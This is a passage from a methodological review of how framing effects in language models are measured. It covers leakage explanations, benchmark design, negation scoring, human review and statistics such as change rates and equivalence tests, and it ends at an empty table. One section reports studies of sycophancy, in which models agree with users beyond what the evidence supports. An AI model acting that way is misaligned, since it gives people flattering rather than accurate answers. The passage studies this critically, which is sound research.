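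A larger experiment suggests that ambiguity can't fully explain the framing effect. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested 1,697 US adults on four scenarios each. With the standard wording, the share choosing the gamble was 23.7 points higher in the loss frame than in the gain frame. With complete descriptions of both options, the gap was about 10 points (34.9% versus 25.0%). "At least" is no longer a natural reading when the text accounts for everyone, so something else must cause the remaining gap. The "at least" reading may explain some of the part that complete descriptions removed, but DeKay notes that a theory based on how positive or negative each option sounds can make the same predictions.

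A model trained on human writing could also read "200" as "at least 200." Researchers can check this by asking the model what the number means in a fresh conversation, so that its answer doesn't just justify an earlier choice.

### When the speaker is the user

In the leakage examples, the speaker usually knows something relevant that the listener doesn't. A chatbot may have more information about surgery or startups than the person asking it for advice, but that person knows more about their own hopes and fears. In Zhang and colleagues' investment scenario, someone who mentions a 40% chance of failure may be more afraid of losing the money than someone who mentions a 60% chance of success. The first person may have less to fall back on, or may want help saying no to a friend.

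The frame could then be a reason to change the recommendation, since good advice depends on how well a person can bear a loss. But an investor's worry doesn't make the startup more likely to fail, so it isn't a reason to change an estimate of the facts. The models' small shifts towards caution in that study could be sensible responses to an apparently worried user. Their higher risk ratings are harder to defend, unless "risk" includes how much a loss would hurt that user.

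Mandel's objection applies here too. If a user writes that 10 in 100 patients die, a model that interprets this as at least 10 has a reason to be more cautious than if the user had written that 90 survive. Its response would be consistent with its interpretation, though that interpretation might be wrong.

The leakage account also weakens the argument that models have inherited human biases because frames shift their choices in the same direction as people's. Models learn from text whose writers chose their frames for reasons. A model that has learned to draw sensible inferences from wording would often shift in the same direction as one that has copied a human bias, so the direction alone is not enough to distinguish them.

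But defending the models' shifts requires evidence about users that nobody seems to have collected. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a leakage explanation must show that the circumstances leading speakers to use a frame also justify the listener's response. For chatbots, this means showing that people who write about failure want or need more cautious advice. Researchers could measure people's savings and tolerance for risk, have them describe a decision to a chatbot in their own words, and check whether people with less savings or less tolerance for risk mention failure more often.

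### Tests that could separate inference from bias

Leong and colleagues' design would be easy to apply to language models. In one conversation, a model would read a one-sided description and estimate the missing background, such as the survival rate without surgery. In a new conversation, it would receive that estimate along with both the survival and mortality figures, and decide. If most of the framing gap reappeared, inferences about the background would be enough to explain it. No one appears to have published this test on a language model.

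A simpler test is to state the background in both versions. If the gap then disappears, it was probably due to inference. Chandramouli and Gernand came close to this by giving models information cards they could open. In their comparison with mirrored scenarios, the framing gap was within 10 points in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. The frame still clearly swayed the models in 10 combinations, and the other 6 were inconclusive. This is some evidence against inference as the explanation, but the models mostly opened cards about the worst case and the reliability of the options, and those cards may not have covered what the frame suggested.

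Researchers could also follow Ghasemi and colleagues and change the information about the speaker included in the prompt. If the prompt states that a computer picked the wording at random, a sensible reader should ignore the frame.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a related test on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user more than the evidence warrants. They used claims instead of frames, giving four recent models exam questions along with a statement that endorsed a wrong answer, and varied who made the statement. The models followed credible-looking sources much more often than the user, and followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. Whether the user would see the answer made little difference. The models were therefore responding partly to how good the evidence looked, as the inference account requires.

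They still gave a lot of weight to unsupported opinions. In another comparison, where half the suggested answers were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21%. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Training a model to ignore frames might have a similar drawback if it made the model less responsive to what users reveal about themselves.

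How researchers measure sycophancy depends on whether they think wording carries information. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reverses the assumption in a user's question and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. It attributes any change in the answer to framing alone, on the grounds that the model's information has not changed. Sher and McKenzie would dispute that the information is unchanged. *BASIL* (2025) avoids the problem by using probability theory to separate sycophancy from a rational response to what the user has said. It still finds clear evidence of sycophancy across several models.

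Inference from the frame is easiest to rule out as an explanation when the prompt contains everything needed for a correct answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) uses simple numerical comparisons whose correct answer is "more", "less" or "equal", and finds that the wording makes models more likely to make particular errors. A speaker's hopes don't affect which of two numbers is larger, so at least some framing effects in models are mistakes.

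### Should models respond as people do?

Even if a framing effect is reasonable in people, developers still have to decide whether they want it in a model. Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) raise this question in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, using a dataset called WildFrame. They took 1,000 real texts with a clear sentiment, recast each in a positive or negative light, and asked people and eleven models to judge the sentiment of the result. Every model's responses correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match, and positive reframing influenced both people and models more than negative reframing did. OpenAI's GPT models matched people least.

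Whether a model should closely match human reactions depends on its use. A company that wants to predict how customers will receive an announcement needs a model that reacts to wording as they do, but a company that uses a model to decide on refunds doesn't. WildFrame measures sentiment rather than decisions, so a human-like score doesn't show that a model decides badly.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question two assumptions behind efforts to remove biases from models, including the assumption that biases do people no good. Like Gigerenzer, they point out that a doctor may choose the positive wording after considering the alternatives, in which case the wording gives the patient useful guidance.

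The other assumption is that a model without biases would be neutral. Dentella and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that can stay on course and hit three pedestrians or turn and hit one. A bias towards inaction would keep it on course, but a developer who corrects this bias also takes a side. They see developers as able either to remove all such biases or to keep the ones that work well in practice. The second option requires someone to decide what counts as working well, which will vary between people and situations.

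Their point about neutrality is more convincing for the car than for framing, because correcting a bias towards inaction means taking a view on what the car should do. A framing effect can be corrected without deciding which treatment is better, since a model can prefer either one as long as the wording doesn't determine its choice.

### The case for giving everyone the same advice

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that patients should ideally get consistent answers from the same evidence, however they phrase the question. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and 6,614 pairs of questions, such as whether a treatment works and whether it does not work. A judge model recorded what each answer implied about the evidence. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to a positive and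 a negative question. Framing added only about 4 points to the 24% disagreement between repeats. Even a small effect is hard to excuse here, because the trial results don't depend on what the patient hopes.

*FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, keeping the evidence fixed and changing which answer the question named. A model could have high average accuracy and still have almost no robustness to reframing.

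Personal recommendations are less clear-cut, since the user's wishes do matter. The argument for consistency is that phrasing is an unreliable guide to those wishes. A patient who writes that 10% of patients die may be frightened, or may have copied the figure from a consent form. In the second case, two patients with the same illness and the same wishes could get different advice because their hospitals use different forms, and neither would know. If the patient is frightened and the wording makes the model more discouraging, the patient may take its answer as independent confirmation of the fear.

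A defender of the leakage account can reply that good doctors notice when a patient sounds afraid. But a good doctor would then ask about the fear, and a model can do the same. It can state both the survival and mortality figures, as Gigerenzer recommends for human advisers, and ask how the user would cope with a bad outcome. It would then base its recommendation on the user's reply instead of a guess from the phrasing. Zhang and colleagues' test required models to make a recommendation straight away, so they could not ask first. A test that let them ask could show whether they treat worried phrasing as a reason to find out more or only as a reason to advise against the action.

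## Do the two versions of a scenario pose the same problem?

A researcher with one pair of stories can read both to check that they describe the same decision. But many studies now use thousands of pairs, and nobody reads most of them. Researchers produce these pairs by filling in templates or by asking a language model to rewrite existing stories.

### Filling in a template

One fairly safe method is to write the wording that matters by hand and let a model supply only the background. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used it to produce 30,000 tests of 30 biases, which they gave to 20 models. They worked in four steps:

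1. For each bias, they wrote two templates with gaps in them, a control and a treatment. The fixed text contains the question, the answer options and the difference that should reveal the bias.
2. They had GPT-4o name eight manager jobs in each of 25 industries and invent a decision for each job, which gave 200 scenarios.
3. GPT-4o filled the gaps to suit each scenario, while a program supplied any numbers that the test needed. Where both templates had the same gap, the software filled it once and copied the text across.
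4. Each model answered the two versions in separate conversations. It could reason freely before choosing a point on a 7-point or 11-point scale, and the software reversed the order of the options in half of the tests.

In one anchoring test, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must allocate a budget for promoting a new service. In the control, the model answers what percentage the manager would allocate. In the treatment, it first answers whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%, a number the program generated.

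The copying in step 3 is the best feature of this design. If GPT-4o writes something odd about the company, the oddity appears in both versions and can't explain a difference between them.

The bias score compares the two answers, a₁ and a₂. Its most common form is (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂), multiplied by 1 or −1 depending on how the test arranges its options. If a manager rates a supplier 6 out of 7 in the positive frame and 4 in the negative frame, the score is (6 − 4) / 6, or 0.33. Because the difference is divided by the larger answer, the same two-point fall scores 0.29 when it is from 7 to 5 and 0.67 when it is from 3 to 1.

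All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models, which dated from 2024. The average score for framing was 0.41, among the highest. On status quo bias, the models tended to prefer change.

A program that chose answers at random scored about zero on average, because its upward and downward shifts cancelled out. When Malberg and colleagues ignored the direction of the shifts, the random program averaged 0.54 and the real models averaged between 0.32 and 0.41. They used this undirected score to compare how biased the models were overall, so the comparison reflects inconsistency as well as bias.

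### Templates whose versions differ in more than wording

Copying the background keeps it constant, but the hand-written difference can still change the problem. These are five of the 30 tests:

| Bias | Difference between the versions | Same problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | One gives a percentage for a good result, the other the remaining percentage for the bad result | Yes, logically |
| Survivorship | The control reports how common a trait is among successes and failures, the treatment only among successes | No, a fact is missing |
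| Information | The control asks how confident the manager is in a plan, the treatment whether the manager needs more information | No, the question is different |
| Risk compensation | The treatment adds a new regulation that reduces the risk | No, the risk is lower |
| Planning fallacy | The treatment adds how far similar projects overran | No, and the answer should change |

Some of these pairs are sensible tests of the biases they target. In the planning test, a model shows the bias if it allows too little extra time after reading about past overruns, so the design resembles a positive control. But a changed answer in the last four tests does not violate description invariance, because the descriptions are not equivalent. For example, a manager who takes a little more risk after a regulation makes doing so safer is responding to a change in the situation.

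Information bias had the highest average score of the 30 biases, at 0.54. A manager can be fairly confident in a plan and still want more information before carrying it out, so part of that score may come from asking two different questions. Averaging all 30 biases mixes such cases with genuine framing effects.

In the anchoring pair, the number 87 is arbitrary, but nothing in the prompt indicates this, and a reader could reasonably take it as a hint about what the company usually spends. In that case the two versions lack information equivalence, even though the anchor states no fact about the budget.

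### "Should" and "should not"

Adding "not" appears to be an easier way to make matched versions, since it changes one word and leaves the rest of the story the same. The answers must then be converted before they can be compared, because agreeing that someone should do something is the opposite of agreeing that they should not.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, used this method to audit 23 models on 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and has just worked at a business that would be easy to rob. The model reads a proposed decision and must agree or disagree. The researchers convert its answer to a common scale, on which 1 means that it endorses the robbery and 0 means that it does not:

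| Proposal | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store | 1 | 0 |
| They should not rob the store | 0 | 1 |

Two more proposals mention the goal: they should save their daughter even if it means robbing the store, and they should not save her if it means robbing the store. Elkins and Chun converted the answers to these in the same way. They ran each prompt 30 times, usually at temperature 0.7, and report 39,975 valid decisions. That total must include answers from three models they excluded, since 23 models could have given at most 38,640 (23 × 14 × 4 × 30).

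For a given model and dilemma, the highest endorsement rate among the four proposals exceeded the lowest by an average of 52 percentage points. The average gap was 81 points for small open models and 36 for both the American and the Chinese commercial models.

The most striking result came from the small open models, which endorsed the action 29% of the time when the proposal contained "should" and 80% when it contained "should not". Elkins and Chun took this as evidence that these models respond to words such as "rob the store" and fail to process the "not", and described them as effectively endorsing robbery.

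### Does rejecting "should not" mean "should"?

Suppose a colleague wonders whether to bring a cake to the office. The cake is optional, so it would be odd to insist either that she should bring it or that she should not. Logicians call "she should" and "she should not" contraries, which means that they can't both be true but can both be false.

A model that always regards an action as permissible but optional will disagree with both the "should" and the "should not" proposals. The scoring converts these answers to endorsement rates of 0% for "should" and 100% for "should not", the largest possible inconsistency, although the model's view never changed.

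A model that tends to answer "disagree" whatever the proposal will get the same result. Converting the endorsement rates back to the original answers suggests that many of the small models did something like this. An endorsement rate of 29% for "should" means that they disagreed 71% of the time, and a rate of 80% for "should not" means that they disagreed 80% of the time. This looks more like the tendency to answer "no" in Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas than like approval of robbery.

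In a follow-up, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) acknowledge that the two statements are contraries and now treat the converted score as an upper limit on real endorsement. The paper covers 16 models and the same 14 dilemmas. It also checks whether a model's rates of agreement with "should" and "should not" add up to 100%, as they ought to if the model must take one side or the other. The sum was 92% for American commercial models, 116% for Chinese ones and only 46% for the four small open models, which rejected both proposals much of the time.

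The follow-up also tested the conversion against human judgement. Two annotators read 198 responses, including the models' reasons, and recorded whether each response supported the action, opposed it, treated it as optional, was uncertain or refused to answer. The conversion had counted 102 of these responses as endorsements, but the annotators agreed with only 63 of those classifications. Of the other 39 responses, 25 gave reasons that opposed the action, eight were uncertain, five were refusals and one treated the action as optional.

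38% of the counted endorsements were not genuine. The 25 contradictory responses may be partly due to the answer format, which made models state their decision before their reasons. When a model disagrees with "should not rob" and then explains why robbery is wrong, its answer is unreliable but does not endorse robbery.

Human coding also changes the main result. Across all the models, estimated genuine support was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". For the negated proposals as a group, small open models and commercial models had nearly the same rate of genuine support, between 32% and 36%. The large gap between the two kinds of model came mostly from the conversion.

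Because only one response in 198 treated the action as optional, Elkins and Chun conclude that this possibility makes no practical difference. That is reasonable for the dilemmas as a whole, but the sample contains only about 14 responses per dilemma. In the robbery case, American commercial models agreed 40% of the time that the repairman should rob the store, but 98% of the time they disagreed that he should not. Some of those answers may mean that the robbery would be excusable but not required, and the sample is too small to rule that out.

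The conversion is easy to misread. In a dilemma about firing on a building that shelters both terrorists and civilians, the small open models had an endorsement rate of 100% for both "should" and "should not". Under Elkins and Chun's conversion, this means the models agreed with "should fire" and disagreed with "should not fire", which is consistent. Elkins and Chun nevertheless describe the result as ignoring the negation.

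A better pair would be two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "it would be wrong to rob the store" and "it would not be wrong to rob the store". Rejecting one then commits a model to the other, unless the model treats the question as having no answer. Another solution is to let the model choose between "required", "optional", "wrong" and "it depends". Neither solution removes every difference between the versions, since a negative sentence can suggest that someone has already proposed the action, as Elkins and Chun note of "should not".

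### Letting a model rewrite the whole story

Templates and negation both limit what can change. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark that gave models much more freedom to reword a problem. Models took 24,070 existing decision problems about moral dilemmas, medical priorities, US Supreme Court cases and conflicting personal obligations, and rewrote them in three ways. Value-tinted versions draw attention to a value such as security or independence, temporal versions stress an option's near or distant consequences, and vivid versions describe an option as an immediate scene.

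Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every rewrite from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

| Criterion | What the model judged | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| Structural integrity | Whether the original facts survive | 3 |
| Framing salience | Whether a reader can notice the intended frame | 2 |
| Framing purity | Whether the text avoids openly recommending an option | 3 |
| Naturalness | Whether the text reads fluently | 2 |

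If a rewrite failed any criterion, a different model tried again, and the researchers discarded the rewrite if the second attempt also failed. When several rewrites passed, they chose between them partly by salience, so the process favoured noticeable frames.

The minimum for facts is lenient, since a score of 3 allows one or two minor details to be added or dropped. The judge was also instructed to treat changes in how soon consequences occur as framing, not as changes of fact, though timing often matters to a decision. In one temporal rewrite, money for a community's "immediate needs" becomes money for its "enduring needs", which could be different needs. GPT-4.1-mini gave this rewrite full marks on all four criteria.

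Another rewrite that received full marks concerns sacrificing a child to prevent a disaster. The original says the sacrifice would certainly work. The rewrite also calls it the "singular" path to survival, which implies that there is no alternative. Someone who refused the sacrifice in the original because they hoped for another solution would have a good reason to reconsider.

Hwang and colleagues compared three small open models' answers to the original and rewritten problems. They also measured how often ordinary paraphrases, with no intended frame, changed the answers. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, with the figure for paraphrases in brackets:

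| Rewrite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vivid | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Value-tinted stories changed far more decisions than paraphrases did, but vivid descriptions changed no more than paraphrases. The 28.6% average in the paper's summary is for Llama alone. The average for all three models is 27.6%.

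The value-tinted rewrites had the largest effect and also the lowest average score for preserving facts, 4.44 out of 5, compared with 4.95 for the temporal rewrites and 4.92 for the vivid ones. They were therefore the most likely to have changed the problem. This doesn't show that changed facts caused the effect, and 4.44 is still a high score. Repeating the analysis with only the rewrites that human readers judged free of factual changes would test directly whether the effect depends on changed facts.

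Tone is another possible cause. The instructions for value-tinted rewrites required roughly the original length but allowed the tone to change. A model might therefore have changed its answer because a story sounded more alarming, whichever value it emphasised.

### Questions that contain a suggested answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark whose questions suggest different answers to the same case, uses "framing" in yet another sense. In one legal example, someone wants to file a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. The task is to choose the correct legal category, which is "courts".

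A model might then have to answer "Is this a courts question?", "Is this a consumer question?" or "This is not a courts question, correct?". The right answers are yes, no and no. Some questions contain a false presupposition, such as "This is a consumer question, correct?". Others give a poor reason for the correct category. For example, the question might be whether this is a courts question because the person is unhappy with a shop that closed, and the benchmark's correct answer is "no".

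These questions are not equivalent, and a model that gave the same answer to all of them would be wrong about half the time. They don't need to be equivalent because each has its own correct answer, which lets the researchers measure mistakes directly without treating every change of answer as an error.

The multiple-choice questions give the clearest evidence of an effect. The models answered 55% to 62% correctly when the question suggested no answer, 70% to 90% when it suggested the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it suggested a wrong one.

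The yes–no results are harder to interpret. No model answered every question about any case correctly, but each case had about 63 such questions, so this standard is even stricter than Oh and Demberg's test with 16 versions. The models got only 52% to 61% of individual answers right, when guessing would give about 50%. Some errors may come from the negative questions, because "no" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" could mean either "no, that is incorrect" or "no, it is not a courts question".

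### Correcting a flawed pair

Length, tone, severity and implied facts can all change together when someone writes the two versions separately. Consider this invented pair:

- Gain version: "Forecasters expect a frost tonight at a nursery with 120 saplings. If the staff use heaters, 40 saplings will survive. If they use sprinklers, there is a one-in-three chance that all 120 saplings will survive and a two-in-three chance that no saplings will survive."
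- Loss version: "A brutal frost is about to strike a struggling family nursery with 120 saplings. The owner has already lost one crop this year and is desperate. Experts warn that if the staff use their old heaters, at least 80 saplings will die. If they use sprinklers, there is a one-in-three chance that no saplings will die and a two-in-three chance that all 120 saplings will die."

The arithmetic is right, since 40 survivors out of 120 means 80 deaths. But the loss version has four other problems:

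| Difference | Why it matters | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length: 66 words against 44 | The extra text could change the answer whatever it describes | Use the same sentences in both, with 46 words each |
| Tone: "brutal", "strike", "desperate" | A model may respond to the alarm, not to the word "die" | Write "a hard frost" in both |
| Severity: the owner has already lost a crop | Losing every sapling could now close the business, a good reason to avoid the gamble | Leave out the owner's troubles, or include them in both |
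| Implied facts: "at least", "old heaters", "experts warn" | More than 80 saplings may die, the heaters may break down, and knowledgeable people seem to advise against them | Write "exactly" in both, and remove "old" and the experts |

The owner's troubles favour the heaters, which guarantee some survivors, while the implied facts favour the sprinklers. These influences could cancel out, so the researcher would learn very little even from a framing gap of zero.

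Here is the corrected pair:

- Gain version: "Forecasters expect a hard frost tonight at a nursery with 120 saplings. If the staff use heaters, exactly 40 saplings will survive. If they use sprinklers, there is a one-in-three chance that all 120 saplings will survive and a two-in-three chance that no saplings will survive."
- Loss version: "Forecasters expect a hard frost tonight at a nursery with 120 saplings. If the staff use heaters, exactly 80 saplings will die. If they use sprinklers, there is a one-in-three chance that no saplings will die and a two-in-three chance that all 120 saplings will die."

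"Survive" and "die" are direct opposites, whereas "saved" would also give the staff credit for the result. In both versions, the good outcome of the gamble comes before the bad one. However, the sure option contains the number 40 in one version and 80 in the other, and a model might react to the larger number. The researcher could remove this difference by having the heaters protect half of the saplings, so that both versions contain the number 60, and giving the sprinklers a one-in-two chance. The researcher would still need to vary the order and labels of the options.

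### What human reviewers catch

Software can count words, check that the numbers add up and confirm that a model followed a simple instruction. For seven of their 30 biases, Malberg and colleagues used such a program to check whether the text in the gaps followed instructions such as "do not include any numbers". It did so at least 96.7% of the time for each bias.

They also read 300 tests themselves and found three with flaws that could affect the result. The automatic check covered only two of these. A program that looks for numbers won't detect that "old heaters" implies a risk of breakdown, or that a control and a treatment contain different questions.

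A small sample can also miss flawed tests. The 300 tests reviewed included only ten for each bias. If a fifth of the tests for one bias were flawed, a sample of ten would still contain no flawed tests about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The reviewers checked whether GPT-4o had filled the gaps as instructed, but a test can pass that check even if its two templates pose different problems. Someone therefore has to review the templates as well.

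A second model can read far more text than people can, but it may be least reliable at judging whether the facts were preserved, which is the most important check. When Hwang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini's scores with those of three human annotators, the correlation was 0.81 for naturalness but only 0.62 for preserving facts, the lowest of the four criteria. Awkward prose is easier to notice than a single adjective that removes an alternative from the story.

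Elkins and Chun had a similar problem when they tried to replace their annotators with GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with the human verdict on 81% of responses, but it never used the categories for responses that took no side. A judge could miss all of those and still score well, because 174 of the 198 responses clearly supported or opposed the action. The responses that took no side showed why rejecting "should not" does not always mean "should".

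Human annotators also disagree. The two in that study gave the same verdict on 82% of responses, and the project lead settled the rest. Specialist subjects need specialist reviewers. For FramingQA, lawyers, a doctor and people with experience in finance and robotics set the correct answers. A model only proposed wordings, which these reviewers accepted or rejected.

Reviewers who see both versions side by side know that the two should match, so they may overlook a difference. It would be better to show each reviewer only one version and ask them to list everything it states or suggests about each option. If readers of the loss version write that the heaters might fail and readers of the gain version don't, the pair needs revision. The researcher can also ask the model to do the same in a fresh conversation, because it may infer something that no human reviewer did.

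## Is the shift larger than chance, and does it survive other wordings?

Even two perfectly matched versions will sometimes get different answers by chance. A framing effect has to be larger than this variation. It should also appear in several stories and persist when they are reworded, since otherwise the cause could be one unusual story or sentence.

### How much disagreement chance produces

Suppose a model chooses the sure option with probability p in the gain version of a story and q in the loss version. Researchers can compare its answers in three ways:

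| Measure | Formula for one story | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Framing gap | p − q | How far the frame moves the model's choices, and in which direction |
| Change rate | p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) | How often a gain answer and a loss answer differ |
| Repeat disagreement | 2p(1 − p) for gain, 2q(1 − q) for loss | How often two answers to the identical prompt differ |

Two independent answers differ when the model chooses the sure option under gain and the gamble under loss, or the reverse. The change rate is the sum of the probabilities of these two outcomes. If p and q are both 0.9, the change rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1. The frame has no effect on this model, but a researcher who ran each version once would still expect to see the answer change in 18% of stories.

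The baseline for a framing effect is how often the model's answers differ when the same wording is repeated. In the invented archive story, the model chose the careful plan in 81% of gain runs and 46% of loss runs, so a gain answer and a loss answer differ 52% of the time. Two answers differ 31% of the time when both come from gain wording and 50% when both come from loss wording, an average of 40%. Most of the 52% is therefore ordinary variation between runs, and framing adds 12 points. This excess always equals (p − q)², where p and q are the rates of choosing the careful plan under the two frames, which here is 0.35².

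The change rate detects small effects poorly because it rises with the square of the gap, so a 10-point gap raises it by only 1 point. Its advantage is that opposite shifts in different stories can't cancel out, as they can in an average gap, because squares are never negative. The 34% change rate in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments is convincing because identical prompts disagreed only 7% of the time.

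In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make repeats agree, unless the low temperature is itself of interest. Suppose a model's probability of giving the first answer to a two-option question is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of questions. At temperature 1, differences between the questions contribute a variance of 1/12, and randomness between runs adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Averaging over many runs removes the 1/6. Near temperature zero, every probability becomes 0 or 1, so the full 1/4 comes from differences between questions and no number of repeats can reduce it.

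### Twenty runs of one story are not twenty stories

A model's answers to one story usually resemble each other more than its answers to different stories. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the variance in the answers that comes from differences between stories. If a model chose the sure option 95% of the time in half of the stories and 5% of the time in the other half, ρ would be about 0.8.

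With n runs of each story, N answers carry about as much information about stories in general as N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. Ten stories with 20 runs each give 200 answers, but with ρ at 0.8 the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.8, or 16.2. The 200 answers are worth about 12. Other designs with the same correlation compare as follows:

| Stories | Runs of each | Answers | Equivalent independent answers |
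|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 12 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 12 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 48 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Running the same ten stories ten times as often adds almost no information. Medical researchers have the same problem when they sample several patients from each doctor's practice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that, in the extreme case, if all the patients in a practice were identical, measuring more than one of them would not help. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. According to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 in groups of 1,000 people makes the true standard error 3.3 times the naive one.

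Matched versions remove part of this problem. If a model is cautious about floods, it will be cautious in both frames, and subtracting one percentage from the other cancels the caution. But the gap itself still varies from story to story. Suppose it averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 20. With ten stories, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would extend about 14 points either way, even with a million runs per story.

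A large number of runs can make a study look larger than it is. Huang made 1.35 million model calls but calculated uncertainty from no more than 18 dilemmas, because the calls measured each dilemma precisely without adding new ones. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages tripled once the calculation accounted for questions that shared a passage.

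Repeats are still useful when there are many questions and few runs of each. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness between runs usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does. On a programming test with 164 problems, averaging over repeats reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 8 points to 2–4. Framing studies that run a handful of stories dozens of times need more stories rather than more runs.

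The right calculation also depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A researcher who claims only that a model responds to the frame in these ten stories can treat the stories as fixed and count the runs. To make a claim about flood stories, or about decisions in general, the researcher needs the wider interval.

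### Resampling by scenario

A simple way to get that wider interval is to resample whole scenarios, which is a form of bootstrapping. Zhang and colleagues' software drew 240 scenarios at random from their 240 base scenarios, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appeared several times and others not at all. Each draw included all of that scenario's answers, from every model and at every probability. The software then recalculated the change rate and repeated the process 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval, from 30.5% to 34.4%.

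Treating the 6,644 comparisons as independent would have given an interval of about 31.3% to 33.5%. The correct interval is about 1.7 times as wide, so the comparisons provide as much information as roughly 2,200 independent ones. With 240 scenarios, that is still a large sample.

The method becomes unreliable with few scenarios. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for these standard corrections, and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. *Position* (2025) argues against using the standard formulas at all when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points.

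### Showing that a frame makes little difference

Suppose a model chooses the sure option in 12 of 20 gain runs and 9 of 20 loss runs. The gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about −15 to +41. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the frame has no effect, because the data are also compatible with a gap larger than the human average for disease-type problems. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a small enough test cannot detect any effect.

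An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the gap is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter in practice, such as 10 points. The researcher then tests separately whether the data rule out a gap of +10 or more and a gap of −10 or less. If they rule out both, the researcher concludes that the gap is smaller than the margin in either direction. With the usual 5% level for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10.

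Passing an equivalence test takes more data than many studies collect. If a model chooses each option half the time whatever the frame, a researcher needs about 430 independent answers per frame for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 10 points. A 5-point margin requires about 1,700. Answers to the same story are not independent, so each adds less information. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) accounts for this by running its equivalence tests on one value per question instead of on every answer.

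A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models showed a statistically significant difference between the languages, but it was never more than 4.8 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test.

The choice of margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points for human ratings of translations on a 100-point scale, partly because raters typically disagree by more than that. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7. A framing study could base its margin on the positive control. A framing gap of 4 points is minor if changing the facts moves a model's choices by 80 points, but concerning if it moves them by only 10.

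A researcher can also report the tightest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, instead of setting a pass mark. Readers can then apply their own standard. "The gap is at most 9 points" is more informative than "the model passed" because it shows how close the result was.

### Six models and 11,519 choices

Chandramouli and Gernand's November 2026 study used a margin set in advance, mirrored scenarios and paraphrases, and its conclusions depend on how one combines the three. It tested six models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick.

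Each of the four topics puts 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky option saves either everything or nothing. The risky option's chance of saving everything is one in three for the outbreak and the storm, and somewhere between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire.

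Every topic had an original version, two paraphrases in the same frame and a mirrored version in the opposite frame. In a quarter of the runs, the model saw only the scenario. In the rest, it could also read up to two, three or four of seven information cards about the options before it decided. With 30 runs of every combination, the design called for 11,520 choices. The researchers excluded one run, in which GPT-4o named all seven cards when asked to choose.

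A model counted as "swayed" if its gap was at least 10 points and the 95% interval excluded zero, and as "within threshold" if the whole interval lay inside ±10 points. Any other result was inconclusive. The researchers wrote these rules down after the first 360 runs and before the rest. The 95% interval makes the "within threshold" test slightly stricter than the usual equivalence test.

The main comparison left out the paraphrases, so that each topic counted once in each frame. These are the framing gaps in percentage points:

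| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
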